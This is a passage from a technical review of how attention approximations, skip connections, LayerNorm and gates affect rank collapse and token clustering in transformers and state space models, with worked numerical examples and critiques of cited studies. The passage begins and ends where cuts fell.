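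Another remedy is to sharpen attention as the text grows. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, explains that the softmax divides by a sum over n tokens, so the weights approach 1/n unless the scores also grow. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, therefore multiply the scores by a factor proportional to log n.

Rigollet describes a simple case in which every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ and the attention scores are multiplied by γ log n, where n is the number of tokens. For very long texts, one layer makes all tokens point in the same direction if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), but leaves the similarities unchanged if γ is above it, because each token then attends almost only to itself. For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2, and exactly at the threshold one layer raises the similarity from 0.5 to 0.8. With 1,024 tokens, γ = 2 means multiplying the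 scores by about 14.

### Clusters that last

Tokens can stay in separate groups for a long time before they become identical. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens as points on a sphere and depth as continuous time. Each point moves toward a weighted average of all the points, and a parameter β sets how strongly the weights favor nearby ones. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends in a single cluster.

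Geshkovski and colleagues proved that this can take a very long time if the tokens start in well-separated groups. Each group first contracts almost to a point, and the groups then stay apart for a time that grows at least as fast as e^((1−α)β), where α is the highest cosine similarity between tokens in different groups. For groups at right angles (α = 0), raising β from 10 to 20 makes the guaranteed minimum time about 22,000 times longer. In a small simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two clusters formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356. If one layer corresponds to one unit of time, 356 layers is far more than most transformers have.

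Similar clusters appear under a causal mask. In a simulation from *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), 200 tokens that started evenly spread had formed seven clusters by time 150. The clusters hardly moved until at least time 500 and later merged one after another.

The theory greatly simplifies transformers. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024), which studies how clusters first form among very many tokens, leaves out the MLPs and sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity, assumptions it describes as strong in its conclusion. Rigollet provides some evidence from a trained model, ALBERT, in which the similarities between tokens move steadily toward 1 over 48 layers. This fits gradual clustering, but it doesn't show that separate clusters last as long as the theory predicts.

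Long-lived clusters don't require a high-rank attention matrix. Under full attention, tokens in the same cluster have nearly the same attention weights, so with k clusters the matrix is close to one of rank k. Capping the rank at 64 or 256 would therefore not force a handful of clusters to merge, but an approximation that increases the attention weight between clusters could. Suppose there are no skip connections and tokens in each of two equal clusters give 0.01 percent of their weight to the other cluster. The difference between the clusters then takes about 3,500 layers to halve. If an approximation raises that share to 1 percent, the difference halves in about 34 layers.

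## Third view: skip connections, normalization and gates decide

The theorems behind the first two views mostly describe attention-only networks. Transformers also have skip connections, MLPs and LayerNorm, and many recent models have gates. The third view is that these components determine whether token representations collapse, and that it matters little whether the attention matrix is exact, low-rank or sparse.

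### Skip connections and MLPs

Dong and colleagues proved that, with skip connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep the token spread at least as large as in the input, at any depth. The path that bypasses every layer carries the original tokens to the output. If everything the attention layers add is perpendicular to the input, the additions can't cancel any of the original spread.

The proof doesn't say that typical weights behave this way, and Dong and colleagues left a tight lower bound on the spread as an open problem. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose each layer computes X + vPX, where the number v stands in for the value weights. The layer multiplies what the tokens have in common by 1 + v, and their slowest-shrinking difference by 1 + vλ₂, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue of P. Relative to the common part, the difference changes by the factor

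$$\frac{1+v\lambda_2}{1+v}.$$

For v = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the absolute difference between tokens grows by 10 percent per layer. But their common part doubles, so the relative difference is multiplied by 0.55 at each layer and falls to 0.08 percent of its initial value after 12 layers. With v = −0.5, the relative difference instead grows by a factor of 1.9 per layer. A skip connection can preserve the spread, but whether it does depends on the learned value weights.

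An MLP can increase the differences between token representations that remain after attention. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, and this factor multiplies the constant c in the cubic bound c·s³. In the earlier example with c = 1 and a starting spread of 0.5, an MLP with a Lipschitz constant of 3 raises the bound on the spread after three layers from 7 in a billion to 0.012. With a Lipschitz constant of 4, the bound no longer guarantees that the spread decreases.

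A looser limit permits a slower collapse but does not guarantee one, and no MLP can separate tokens that are already identical. Dong and colleagues also point out that a larger Lipschitz constant makes the network more sensitive to small changes in its input and can make training harder. In their experiment with two points on a circle, adding either an MLP or a skip connection stopped or greatly slowed the points' drift toward each other. Only the skip connection also tended to hold the points in place.

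### The dispute over LayerNorm

Dong and colleagues argued that LayerNorm plays no role in preventing collapse. They wrote it as subtracting one vector from every token and then multiplying on the right by a diagonal matrix, which they merged with the value weights. Their argument relies on the fact that multiplying a matrix on the right can't raise its rank.

Wu and colleagues found a mistake in this argument. Multiplying on the right rescales the columns of X, which are features, but LayerNorm rescales the rows, which are tokens. The diagonal matrix therefore belongs on the left, where it can't merge with the value weights. A single rescaling of this kind doesn't raise the exact rank either, but it changes what the next layer averages, so a stack of such layers no longer computes plain averages of the input. For example, the mean of two perpendicular unit vectors has length 0.71, and LayerNorm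 restores it to 1.

Their analysis simplifies LayerNorm to this rescaling by omitting the subtraction of the mean. This is the same as RMSNorm, which many large language models use.

Wu and colleagues first proved that LayerNorm doesn't always prevent the tokens from collapsing. If every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects the tokens without changing the angles between them, the tokens still converge exponentially to a single point. Besides the conditions for their mask bound, the theorem assumes that every token can eventually influence every other and that the tokens start linearly independent. Linearly independent tokens all lie on one side of some plane through the origin. Their averages point in directions between them, and rescaling doesn't change a direction, so the cone that contains the tokens can only narrow.

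The result extends to the causal mask if no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart, which was the case in the sample texts that Wu and colleagues checked for BERT and ALBERT. For a mask with n center nodes and radius r, the spread after t layers is then at most

$$C\,(1-n\varepsilon^{2r})^{t/2r},$$

where ε is again the smallest weight on any allowed link. With 128 tokens, full attention has 128 centers and the causal mask has one. This bound therefore separates two masks that the bound without LayerNorm could not.

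### Two tokens that stay apart

With other value matrices, LayerNorm can prevent collapse. Wu and colleagues show this with two tokens of two components each, a causal mask, and query and key weights of zero. The second token then averages equally over both tokens. With one number in their value matrix set to 2, every layer uses

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

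The value matrix turns a token (a, b) into (a, 2a + b). The first token attends only to itself, so the ratio of its second component to its first increases by 2 in every layer. After rescaling, the token approaches (0, 1) if its first component started positive, and (0, −1) if it started negative.

Suppose the first token has reached (0, 1). Before rescaling, the second token (a, b) then becomes

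$$\tfrac12\,(a,\; 2a+b+1).$$

The second token's direction stays the same if 2a + 1 = 0, so a must be −0.5. The unit circle has two such points, (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), and only the lower one is stable. From (−1, 0), the second token moves to (−0.707, −0.707), then to (−0.533, −0.846) and (−0.505, −0.863). Starting points on an arc of 150 degrees lead to the stable point. From almost everywhere else on the circle, the second token joins the first at (0, 1).

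At the stable point, the value matrix adds −1 to the second token's second component, which cancels the +1 from the first token. Averaging then halves the vector, and LayerNorm restores its length. Without LayerNorm, the second token would enter the next layer at half its length, so the value matrix would add only −0.5, while the first token would still add +1. The second token would end up at (0, 1).

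The two tokens settle 150 degrees apart, so their spread is close to the maximum for two unit vectors. Their exact rank is 2, but their stable rank is only 1.07 because they point in nearly opposite directions and so lie close to a single line.

Wu and colleagues generalized the example to any number of tokens under a causal mask. For suitable weights, the same network has at least 2^k stationary states of rank k, for every k from 1 to the full rank. They also proved that a set of inputs with positive probability never converges to rank one. In their construction, obtaining all these ranks at once requires an entry in the value matrix at least as large as the number of tokens. With 128 tokens, their bound on the stable rank of a full-rank state is then 1.00006, so the tokens lie almost exactly on a line.

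This refutes the claim that LayerNorm can't matter, but it doesn't show that trained networks use such states. In simulations, the states attracted only inputs from fairly small regions. The construction also depends on the one-way influence between tokens under a causal mask, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether full attention has similar states.

### Components in BERT and other trained models

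To test the components separately, Wu and colleagues compared five versions of BERT on their Wikipedia excerpts. The first had only attention layers, the second added skip connections, the third added LayerNorm instead, the fourth added both, and the fifth was the complete transformer.

In untrained networks, LayerNorm alone kept the token spread stable and well above zero, and a version with 128 layers showed no downward trend. Skip connections alone made the spread unstable, especially in deeper layers. In trained networks, LayerNorm helped in combination with the other components, and the complete transformer stayed relatively stable.

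LayerNorm also fixes the length of the token vectors, so some of its advantage over plain attention may come from preventing them from shrinking. But identical tokens would have zero spread at any length, so the stable spread shows that the tokens remained distinct. Neither of the LayerNorm theorems explains this result, because the value matrices in untrained BERT are random, and are neither orthogonal nor chosen to cancel the pull of other tokens.

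Wu and colleagues also tracked the representations through trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models. In all four, the representations kept full exact rank, and the smallest singular value stayed clearly above zero. But the absolute cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth, so the tokens crowded into a narrow cone. This measure ignores sign, so the cone may open in two opposite directions, as in the two-token example. Other researchers have found that such crowding can help with tasks like clustering.

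### How strong the skip connection must be

*Lambda-Skip Connections* studies skip connections whose strength λ can differ from the usual 1. The analysis covers transformers and state space models together, because both mix the tokens by multiplying them with a matrix M. In a state space model, M is triangular and comes from the recurrent update. One layer computes

$$Y' = D\,(MYW + \lambda Y),$$

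where D rescales each token to length 1 and W holds the value weights. The main theorem guarantees that each layer keeps at least a fraction a of the squared token spread if

$$|\lambda| > \frac{a+\sqrt a}{1-a}\,S\,C_M.$$

S and C_M are upper limits on the Frobenius norms of W and M. For attention, C_M is the square root of the number of tokens. With 128 tokens and value weights of size 1, keeping 90 percent of the squared spread per layer requires λ to exceed 209. The theorem also requires a large enough initial spread, which raises the required λ to about 600,000 for a 12-layer network whose input tokens have length 1 and 768 components. With λ that large, attention contributes almost nothing, much as in networks with very small weights.

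The paper calls its condition too conservative, and much smaller values worked in its experiments. But one of its examples shows that a skip connection can fail to prevent collapse. In a state space model with LayerNorm and two tokens, each layer multiplies the tangent of the angle between the tokens by (1 + λ)/(2 + λ). With λ = 1, the factor is two thirds, and the tokens are practically identical long before layer 64. With λ = 100, about 53 percent of the tangent remains after 64 layers. No positive λ stops the collapse in this example, though a λ below −1.5 does.

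The paper proves that state space models with LayerNorm but no skip connections can collapse exponentially. The proof covers selective models, whose mixing weights depend on the text, but it keeps their decay rate fixed. If LayerNorm is missing too, the collapse can be doubly exponential. The token representations appear twice in the mixing matrix, as they do in attention scores, so mixing and similarity reinforce each other in the same way.

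The experiments used Mamba-2, a selective state space model with 2 billion parameters and 64 layers. The researchers removed the trained model's gates, added a skip connection of strength λ to each layer, and ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts through the model. The tokens collapsed when λ was close to zero and also at the standard value of 1, but larger positive or negative values prevented the collapse. ALBERT's tokens also became very similar when λ was near zero, even with LayerNorm in place. Altering a trained model this way is a harsh test, like removing the skip connections from trained BERT.

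In both models, negative values of λ kept the tokens further apart than positive ones. The factor for X + vPX suggests that this happens because a negative λ subtracts the old representation from the attention output. Both contain the common part, so the subtraction cancels some of it.

Making λ a learned parameter did not reduce the accuracy of transformers, linear transformers or state space models on an image task and a recall task, and sometimes improved it. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show that less collapse caused the improvements.

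### Gates

A gate multiplies the output of a layer by numbers computed from the current token. *Lambda-Skip Connections* describes gates as a multiplicative form of skip connection. In Mamba-2, the relative token spread approached zero in the later layers when the gates were removed and LayerNorm was kept. With the gates but no LayerNorm, the spread did not collapse, but it rose suddenly, a sign of instability.

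Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers*, tested gates on transformers whose tokens are the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule. Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head must draw on some nodes even if none is useful. Their gate lets a head withhold its output:

$$\text{head} = PV \odot \sigma(XW_g + b_g).$$

The sigmoid function σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If a gate reduces the attention output to a tenth of its size, the skip connection's weight relative to attention grows tenfold. In the simple model with λ₂ = 0.1, reducing v from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor per layer from 0.55 to 0.92.

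With gates, the average distance between node representations was 0.78 in a 4-layer model and 0.57 in a 16-layer model. Without gates, the distances were 0.72 and 0.37. Liu and colleagues report this as keeping 73 percent of the initial diversity with gates and 51 percent without. "Initial" refers to the 4-layer model, and they trained a separate model for each depth, so the percentages don't show how the same tokens change from layer to layer. The ungated models had skip connections and normalization, but these evidently did not stop diversity from falling with depth.

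Gates also improved predictions of a solubility measure for molecules. With 16 layers, the average error was 0.068 with gates and 0.095 without. With 10 layers, widening the MLP to add as many parameters as the gates do gave little of the improvement. All the tests used one basic design to predict properties of whole molecules or peptides, so the benefit may not carry over to language models.

In the last layer of the 10-layer model, the gated heads spread their attention more evenly, roughly equivalent to an equal average over 14 nodes, compared with 6 without gating. More even attention usually mixes tokens faster, yet the gated representations were more diverse. This is some of the best evidence for the third view, because the gate, which is outside the attention matrix, seems to have outweighed the mixing.

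Liu and colleagues also argue that gates let a head's output exceed a limit on stable rank. They state that the stable rank of PV can't exceed that of P or of V, but this is true only of exact rank. The four-token matrix A, for example, has a stable rank of 1.03. Multiplying it by the values (1, 10), (1, 10), (1, −10) and (1, −10) gives (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, −1), which have a stable rank of 2. Liu and colleagues did find that gates raised the stable rank of a head's output by about 7 percent in simulations with random weights, but they did not measure it in trained models.

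### Concentration in Mamba

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, looked for related effects in four trained Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Mamba has no attention matrix, but the weight each token places on earlier ones can be reconstructed from the model's recurrent update. In all four models, these weights became concentrated on a few tokens. The most influential token's average share of the weight first passed 20 percent between 56 and 81 percent of the way through the layers and peaked at 23 to 31 percent. In nine transformers, the same share passed 20 percent within the first quarter of the layers and peaked at 57 to 78 percent.

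Mamba has an input gate that controls how strongly each token writes to its state. To find the cause of the concentration, Balasubramanian held this gate at its average value, and the concentration disappeared. The output gates that prevented collapse in Mamba-2 have a different function, so the two findings don't conflict.

The vectors that determine what each token writes to the state were also close to low rank. Eight directions explained 93 to 95 percent of their variation, compared with 65 percent for random vectors. Balasubramanian did not measure whether the tokens became more alike from layer to layer. Heavy reliance on one token favors collapse because all later tokens then share a source, but the experiments with gates removed are more direct evidence of collapse.

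### What the attention matrix still controls

Even when a component prevents complete collapse, the attention matrix can still affect how fast tokens become similar. The factor (1 + vλ₂)/(1 + v) reflects both effects. The table shows how much of the slowest-shrinking difference between tokens remains after 12 layers, relative to what the tokens have in common.

| Network | λ₂ = 0.1 | λ₂ = 0.5 | λ₂ = 0.9 |
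|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connection | Practically none | 0.02 percent | 28 percent |
| Skip connection, v = 1 | 0.08 percent | 3 percent | 54 percent |
| Skip connection, v = 0.1 | 36 percent | 57 percent | 90 percent |

Weakening the attention output makes the choice of attention matrix less important, but even in the last row, slow mixing preserves 2.5 times as much of the difference as fast mixing. An approximation that changes the second eigenvalue could therefore still matter in a complete transformer, particularly a deep one. The experiments on components don't rule this out, because none measured token spread after replacing full attention with a low-rank version in an otherwise identical network.

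## Does low-rank attention make tokens alike sooner?

Without a direct experiment, support for the first half of the remark by Dong and colleagues has to come from mathematics and indirect measurements. The mathematics alone gives little support, because a limit on the rank of the attention matrix doesn't determine how fast a layer mixes tokens.

### A ceiling, not a speed

In the first section, rank-2 attention within two separate pairs of tokens never merged the pairs. The 4 by 4 matrix A cut the token spread tenfold in every layer despite having full rank.

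Linformer can behave like the two pairs. Suppose mean pooling turns 4,096 tokens into 256 blocks of 16 neighbors, and each token gives all its weight to its own block. The attention matrix then has rank 256. If the tokens start as perpendicular unit vectors, the first layer lowers their spread from 64 to 16, because the tokens within each block become identical. Further layers with the same weights change nothing, so the low rank removes some detail in the first layer but doesn't cause a continuing collapse.

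A cap on rank limits how much weight tokens can give themselves. If the weights are non-negative and each row sums to one, no eigenvalue of the attention matrix is larger than 1, and a matrix of rank r has at most r non-zero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is the total weight that tokens give themselves, so with n tokens the average self-weight is at most r/n, or 1/16 in the Linformer example. Full attention can come close to the identity matrix and leave every token nearly unchanged, but low-rank attention on a long text cannot. This gives the remark some support, at least for networks without skip connections.

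For a given total self-weight t, however, a lower rank can make mixing slower. One eigenvalue is always 1, so at most r − 1 others share the remaining t − 1, and the largest of them is at least as large as their average:

$$|\lambda_2| \ge \frac{t-1}{r-1}.$$

The matrix A has t = 1.3 and three other eigenvalues of 0.1. The following matrix has the same diagonal but only rank 2:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.325 & 0.325 & 0.175 & 0.175 \\ 0.325 & 0.325 & 0.175 & 0.175 \\ 0.175 & 0.175 & 0.325 & 0.325 \\ 0.175 & 0.175 & 0.325 & 0.325 \end{pmatrix}$$

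B's second eigenvalue is 0.3. After three layers, B leaves 2.7 percent of the slowest-shrinking difference between tokens and A leaves 0.1 percent, so B keeps the tokens distinct for longer in this example even though it has the lower rank.

### Where the ceiling makes no difference

A head of width 64 can't produce output with a rank above 64 under any kind of attention, so capping the attention matrix's rank at 256 in Linformer or Performer doesn't lower this maximum. The Linear Transformer usually has as many features as the head is wide, so its cap equals the maximum output rank. If its outputs have a lower rank than those of full attention, the cap alone can't be the reason.

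A causal mask removes the cap on kernel attention with positive features, because the masked matrix is triangular and has full exact rank.

With causal attention, too, a full-rank matrix can mix tokens quickly. The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are the tokens' self-weights. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-weight is 1, and the second eigenvalue is the largest self-weight among the other tokens. If each token spreads its weight equally over itself and all earlier tokens, the second token gives itself ½, the third ⅓, and so on. The second eigenvalue is then ½, although the matrix has full rank at any length.

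Rank is still limited in the blocks that describe how later tokens draw on earlier ones. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) derives the limits for image models. In linear attention, the rank of such a block is at most the width of the queries and keys. In Mamba, it is at most the state size multiplied by the rank of a matrix of decay factors, so the limit can be higher. When the width and state size are both 64, softmax attention has the highest limit, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. Because these are only upper limits, they don't predict which of the three makes tokens alike soonest.

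### Flat weights mix faster

A better argument for the remark is that kernel attention often spreads its weight more evenly than softmax attention does. For example, when the tokens (2, −2) and (−2, 2) serve as their own queries and keys, each token under softmax attention gives itself about 82,000 times as much weight as it gives the other. The Linear Transformer's feature map, elu(x) + 1, turns the tokens into (3, 0.135) and (0.135, 3), which lowers the ratio to about 11.

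If every layer used the same attention weights, softmax attention would leave 99.98 percent of the difference between the two tokens after ten layers, and kernel attention would leave 16 percent. Both attention matrices have rank 2, so kernel attention shrinks the difference faster only because its weights are flatter.

A model can sharpen softmax attention by learning longer query vectors, but this works less well with kernel attention. In this example, doubling a query's length squares the softmax ratio, to almost 7 billion, but raises the kernel ratio only from 11 to 21.

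Performer approximates the softmax without bias, but it can still flatten the attention weights. When a query and key are identical and their score is 2.25, the exponentiated score is 9.5. Half of the random-feature samples are below 0.11, and rare, very large ones bring the average up to 9.5. With 256 features, the estimate is therefore usually too low. Smaller scores are less affected, so the largest weights in a row tend to shrink relative to the others.

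In *MHLA*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged the entropy of the attention weights over 500 samples in DeiT-T, a small image classifier. Entropy is highest when all weights are equal, and it was significantly higher for linear attention than for softmax attention. They argue that this is because all queries share a single summary of keys and values, which stops a query from reweighting individual keys. This is too strong, because the weight φ(qᵢ)ᵀφ(kⱼ) depends on both the query and the key. The slow growth of the features is a more likely cause.

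Flat weights can also make the measured rank low. When the attention matrix is close to uniform averaging, a head's output for each token is a common vector plus a small difference. The output matrix may still have an exact rank of 64, but most of its singular values are so small that its stable rank and effective rank are low. Flat weights can therefore produce both low rank and fast mixing, without either causing the other.

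Sharp weights can also make tokens alike. If every token gives all its weight to the first one, the entropy is zero and the tokens are identical after a single layer. Trained softmax models concentrate weight on one token more than recurrent models do. Balasubramanian also measured RWKV, a recurrent language model in which the weight on earlier tokens decays with distance, and found that the most influential token's average share of the weight peaked at 28 percent, compared with 57 to 78 percent in the transformers. When the decay was so steep that only the most recent token counted, the concentration disappeared. Recurrent models may thus have flatter weights, which speeds up mixing, but also depend less on a single shared source, which slows it down.

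### Linear attention with its rank restored

Several groups have tried to raise the rank of linear attention in image models. Fan, Huang and He (2024), in *Breaking the Low-Rank Dilemma of Linear Attention*, replaced only the attention in DeiT-T. The model splits an image into 196 patches, which serve as tokens, and each head is 64 wide. The outputs of four kinds of linear attention had clearly lower rank than those of softmax attention, and so did the summary of keys and values that linear attention computes. These ranks presumably count the singular values above some threshold, since an exact rank below 64 would be unusual for such matrices.

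Their repair, Rank-Augmented Linear Attention (RALA), makes two changes. Leaving out the division by the row sum, the output for token i is

$$y_i^\top = g(x_i)^\top \odot \Big(\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \alpha_j\,\phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top\Big).$$

The numbers α give some tokens more weight in the summary than others. They average 1 and come from a softmax that compares each key with the mean of all queries. The function g is a linear projection of the original token, and its result multiplies the output entry by entry. With both changes, the output reached the full rank of 64.

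Fan and colleagues explain the first change by noting that a sum of matrices can have a higher rank than its parts. In their example, they add two rank-one matrices and give the rank of the sum as 3. The correct rank is 2, because the rank of a sum can't exceed the sum of the ranks. The second change has a clearer effect. The rank of an entrywise product can be as high as the product of the two ranks, so even a low-rank attention output can become full-rank.

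But this also means that we can infer little about the attention matrix from a full-rank output. Suppose attention were uniform and returned the same vector m for every token. Multiplying m by g(xᵢ) would still give each token a different result, and the output could have rank 64. The repair lets information from the original token bypass the attention step, much as a gate or a skip connection does.

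*Fast and Accurate Image Restoration and Generation with Rank Enhanced Linear Attention* (Ai, 2025) takes a similar approach. With 256 tokens and features of width 48, the linear attention matrix has rank at most 48. Rank Enhanced Linear Attention (RELA) adds a small convolution that combines each token's value with those of its neighbors in a 5 by 5 square. This is equivalent to adding a sparse matrix, which may have full rank, to the low-rank attention matrix. In the published examples, the convolution brought both the attention matrix and the output to full rank. The convolution would also keep the outputs distinct if the linear attention were uniform.

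Multi-Head Linear Attention (MHLA), the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes the attention matrix itself. It divides the tokens into M blocks and computes a separate summary of keys and values for each. The queries in each block then use their own learned mixture of the M summaries. This raises the cap on rank from the head width d to

$$\min\Big(n,\; \sum_{b=1}^{M} \min(n_b, d)\Big),$$

where n_b is the number of tokens in block b. For 256 tokens in 16 equal blocks and a head width of 64, the cap rises from 64 to 256, so it no longer restricts the matrix. The measured rank rose substantially, and the entropy fell below even that of softmax attention.

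The table compares the results. Accuracy is the percentage of images classified correctly, and decibels measure how closely a restored hazy photograph matches the clear original.

| Method | Test | Linear attention without the repair | With the repair | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RALA | DeiT-T accuracy | 68.3 to 74.1 (five earlier variants) | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| RELA | Removing haze | 39.28 dB | 41.17 dB | 40.76 dB (local windows) |
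| MHLA | DeiT-T accuracy | 69.8 | 75.8 | 72.2 |

All three repairs improved on plain or earlier linear attention and also beat softmax attention. RELA's gain of 1.89 decibels is roughly 35 percent less squared error, with about 1 percent more parameters. But in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, two of the five earlier variants already had higher accuracy (72.9 and 74.1) than softmax attention, despite their low-rank outputs.

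The repairs also changed more than the rank. In a larger model with RALA, removing the token weights α lowered accuracy from 82.8 to 82.1 percent, while removing the multiplication by g, the step meant to guarantee full rank, lowered it only to 82.5 percent.

MHLA starts with mixtures that favor nearby blocks, so it also makes attention more local. With these mixtures fixed throughout training, DeiT-T still reached 75.1 percent. The tested model also had a convolutional position encoding, which can improve results on its own. Zhang and colleagues measured the image quality of a small generator by Fréchet inception distance (lower is better). Linear attention scored 89.7, softmax attention 68.4, MHLA without extra components 76.4, and MHLA with the position encoding 64.0. MHLA alone therefore closed part of the gap between linear and softmax attention, and adding the convolution closed the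 rest.

Cao, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *UCAN*, tried to sharpen the attention weights in a network that enlarges images by using a different feature map, Hedgehog, which takes exponentials of learned projections of each token and of their negatives. The output's rank rose to 46 for an image of 256 tokens, higher than with the maps based on ReLU and elu(x) + 1. This supports the idea that flat weights lower the rank. But sharpness may not be the only cause, because the finished network also adds a convolution of the values, and Hedgehog can have more features than the other maps.

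These experiments show that linear attention often produces low-rank outputs and that designers can raise the rank. None of them measured the distance between token representations, which can be large in a low-rank matrix and small in a full-rank one.

### The rank of the recurrent state

In linear-attention language models, researchers have mostly measured the recurrent state, the fixed-size matrix that stores information from earlier tokens. The state is neither the attention matrix nor the matrix of token representations. If the state has rank 5, the values read from it at later tokens lie in a five-dimensional space, but they can still differ greatly from one another.

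Nazari and Rusch divide the state's stable rank by its maximum possible value and call the result rank utilization. They prove that low utilization makes reading from the state more sensitive to errors. If every key direction of the state has a non-zero singular value, a small relative error in the query grows in the worst case by a factor of at least 1/√u, where u is the utilization. With u = 0.04, the factor is at least 5.

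They then removed half of the key dimensions from Gated DeltaNet, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and briefly retrained it. The best two methods gave perplexities of 16.3 and 16.4 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.8 for the original model. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so the smaller state did no harm on this test, although the extra training may explain the slight improvement. But with one of these methods, accuracy at finding facts hidden in 4,096 tokens of text fell from 81.3 to 61.9 percent.

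Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, looked at individual heads in Qwen3-Next, which combines linear and softmax attention. Each linear head has a 128 by 128 state. The state's rank was close to 128 in about half of these heads and much lower in the rest. The same heads had low rank on ordinary text, code and mathematics, which suggests that training fixes this property. Highly repetitive input lowered the rank and made it rise and fall with the repetition.

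Sun and colleagues then removed each group of heads in turn. In the Instruct version of the model, accuracy at finding a hidden fact fell from 93.8 percent to 90.6 without the high-rank heads and to 46.9 without the low-rank ones. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75 percent to 68.8 and 25, respectively. The low-rank heads evidently contributed more to accuracy. The contrast was weaker in the Thinking version, where accuracy at finding a hidden fact fell from 90.6 percent to 62.5 without the high-rank heads and to 43.8 without the low-rank ones.

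All these percentages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions. If so, the drop from 93.8 to 90.6 is one question, but the drop from 93.8 to 46.9 is 15 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The two studies also measure rank differently. Sun and colleagues count the singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. A state with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.001 has a rank of 128 by this count, but a stable rank of 1.0001. A head in their high-rank group could therefore have very low utilization as Nazari and Rusch define it. Neither study tests whether a low-rank state makes the token representations more alike.

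### Compressing the weights instead

Kalvakolanu imposed low rank on the learned weights and then measured token representations layer by layer. The study used the singular value decomposition (SVD) to replace each query, key, value and output matrix in attention with its closest lower-rank approximation, which keeps the matrix's strongest directions and drops the rest. In the main tests, the compressed matrices kept one eighth of their directions.

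Compression kept the token representations more varied in an untrained eight-layer network. Averaged over ten random starts, the effective rank after the last layer was 39.94 with compression and 17.45 without. The effective rank was higher with compression in every layer, and the gap widened with depth.

In the trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the effect reversed. At layer 8, compression lowered the effective rank from 4.21 to 3.55 and raised the average cosine similarity between tokens from 0.607 to 0.687. Stable rank and two other measures also fell at nearly every layer. The effect had the same direction in the larger GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, and in GPT-2 Medium the effective rank fell steadily as compression increased.

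Compression changes several things at once. It made the combined value and output weights about 24 percent smaller, which weakens attention's contribution relative to the skip connection. It also raised the entropy of the attention weights from 0.914 to 1.213. If the entropies use natural logarithms, this is like averaging equally over 3.4 tokens instead of 2.5.

To separate the causes, Kalvakolanu compared the compressed network with versions that kept full-rank weights:

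| Version | Untrained: mean decay rate | Trained GPT-2: effective rank at layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.958 | 3.16 |
| Value and output weights made smaller, without truncation | 0.942 | 3.12 |
| Query and key weights rescaled, without truncation | 0.963 | Not tested |
| Full compression | 0.891 | 2.93 |

The study does not define the mean decay rate, but it treats a lower value as slower collapse.

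From these comparisons, Kalvakolanu attributes about a quarter of the effect in untrained networks, and 17 percent in trained GPT-2, to the smaller size of the weights, and the rest to which directions the SVD keeps. In a trained model, heads may need the weak directions that the SVD drops to select particular tokens.

The split is less certain than the percentages suggest. In the untrained networks, shrinking the weights changed the mean decay rate by 0.016, but the ten runs had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, so the change is smaller than its standard error if the runs were independent. In trained GPT-2, the uncompressed model has an effective rank of 3.16 in this comparison and 4.21 in the earlier one, at the same layer. Compression lowered it by 0.23 in one comparison and 0.66 in the other, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the few test sentences used.

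Kalvakolanu also concludes that flatter attention by itself does almost nothing to make tokens more alike. The only test of this rescaled the query and key weights in untrained networks, where attention is usually close to uniform already. Whether flatter attention makes tokens more alike in a trained model remains open.

The study has limited bearing on Linformer or Performer because low-rank weights don't cap the rank of the attention matrix. One eighth of GPT-2's width of 768 is 96 directions, more than the 64 in each head, and the softmax can raise the matrix's rank up to the number of tokens. The study also tested no model larger than 355 million parameters and didn't train the compressed models further. Still, the reversal is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about trained transformers from untrained ones, as much of the theory on rank collapse does.

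### The missing comparison

A literature search found no study that tracks token spread layer by layer in Linformer, Performer or Nyströmformer and compares it with full attention. Fan and colleagues plotted the rank of head outputs in all 12 layers of DeiT-T, and their repair raised the rank in every layer. But they measured the outputs of single heads, before the skip connection adds the previous representation. Balasubramanian compared several architectures across depth, but measured the concentration of weights rather than token spread.

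*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* contains the kind of measurement that is missing for low-rank attention, but it compares softmax with Sinkhorn normalization. It tracks the token spread from the input embeddings through every layer. With skip connections, Sinkhorn kept the tokens clearly further apart in only one of three tests. In the other two, the results were very similar, even though the products of the attention matrices had kept a higher rank under Sinkhorn. A difference between attention matrices may therefore have little effect on the token representations of a network with skip connections.

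A direct test of the remark would measure relative token spread in a trained transformer with full attention and with a low-rank approximation. It would also need to vary rank and flatness separately, for example by comparing sharp low-rank attention with flat full-rank attention. Retraining both versions would show whether the model learns to compensate.

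## Does random sparsity keep tokens apart for longer?

Random links slow rank collapse compared with full attention with equal weights, but they make tokens alike much sooner than a local window with the same number of links does.

### Four masks on 1,024 tokens

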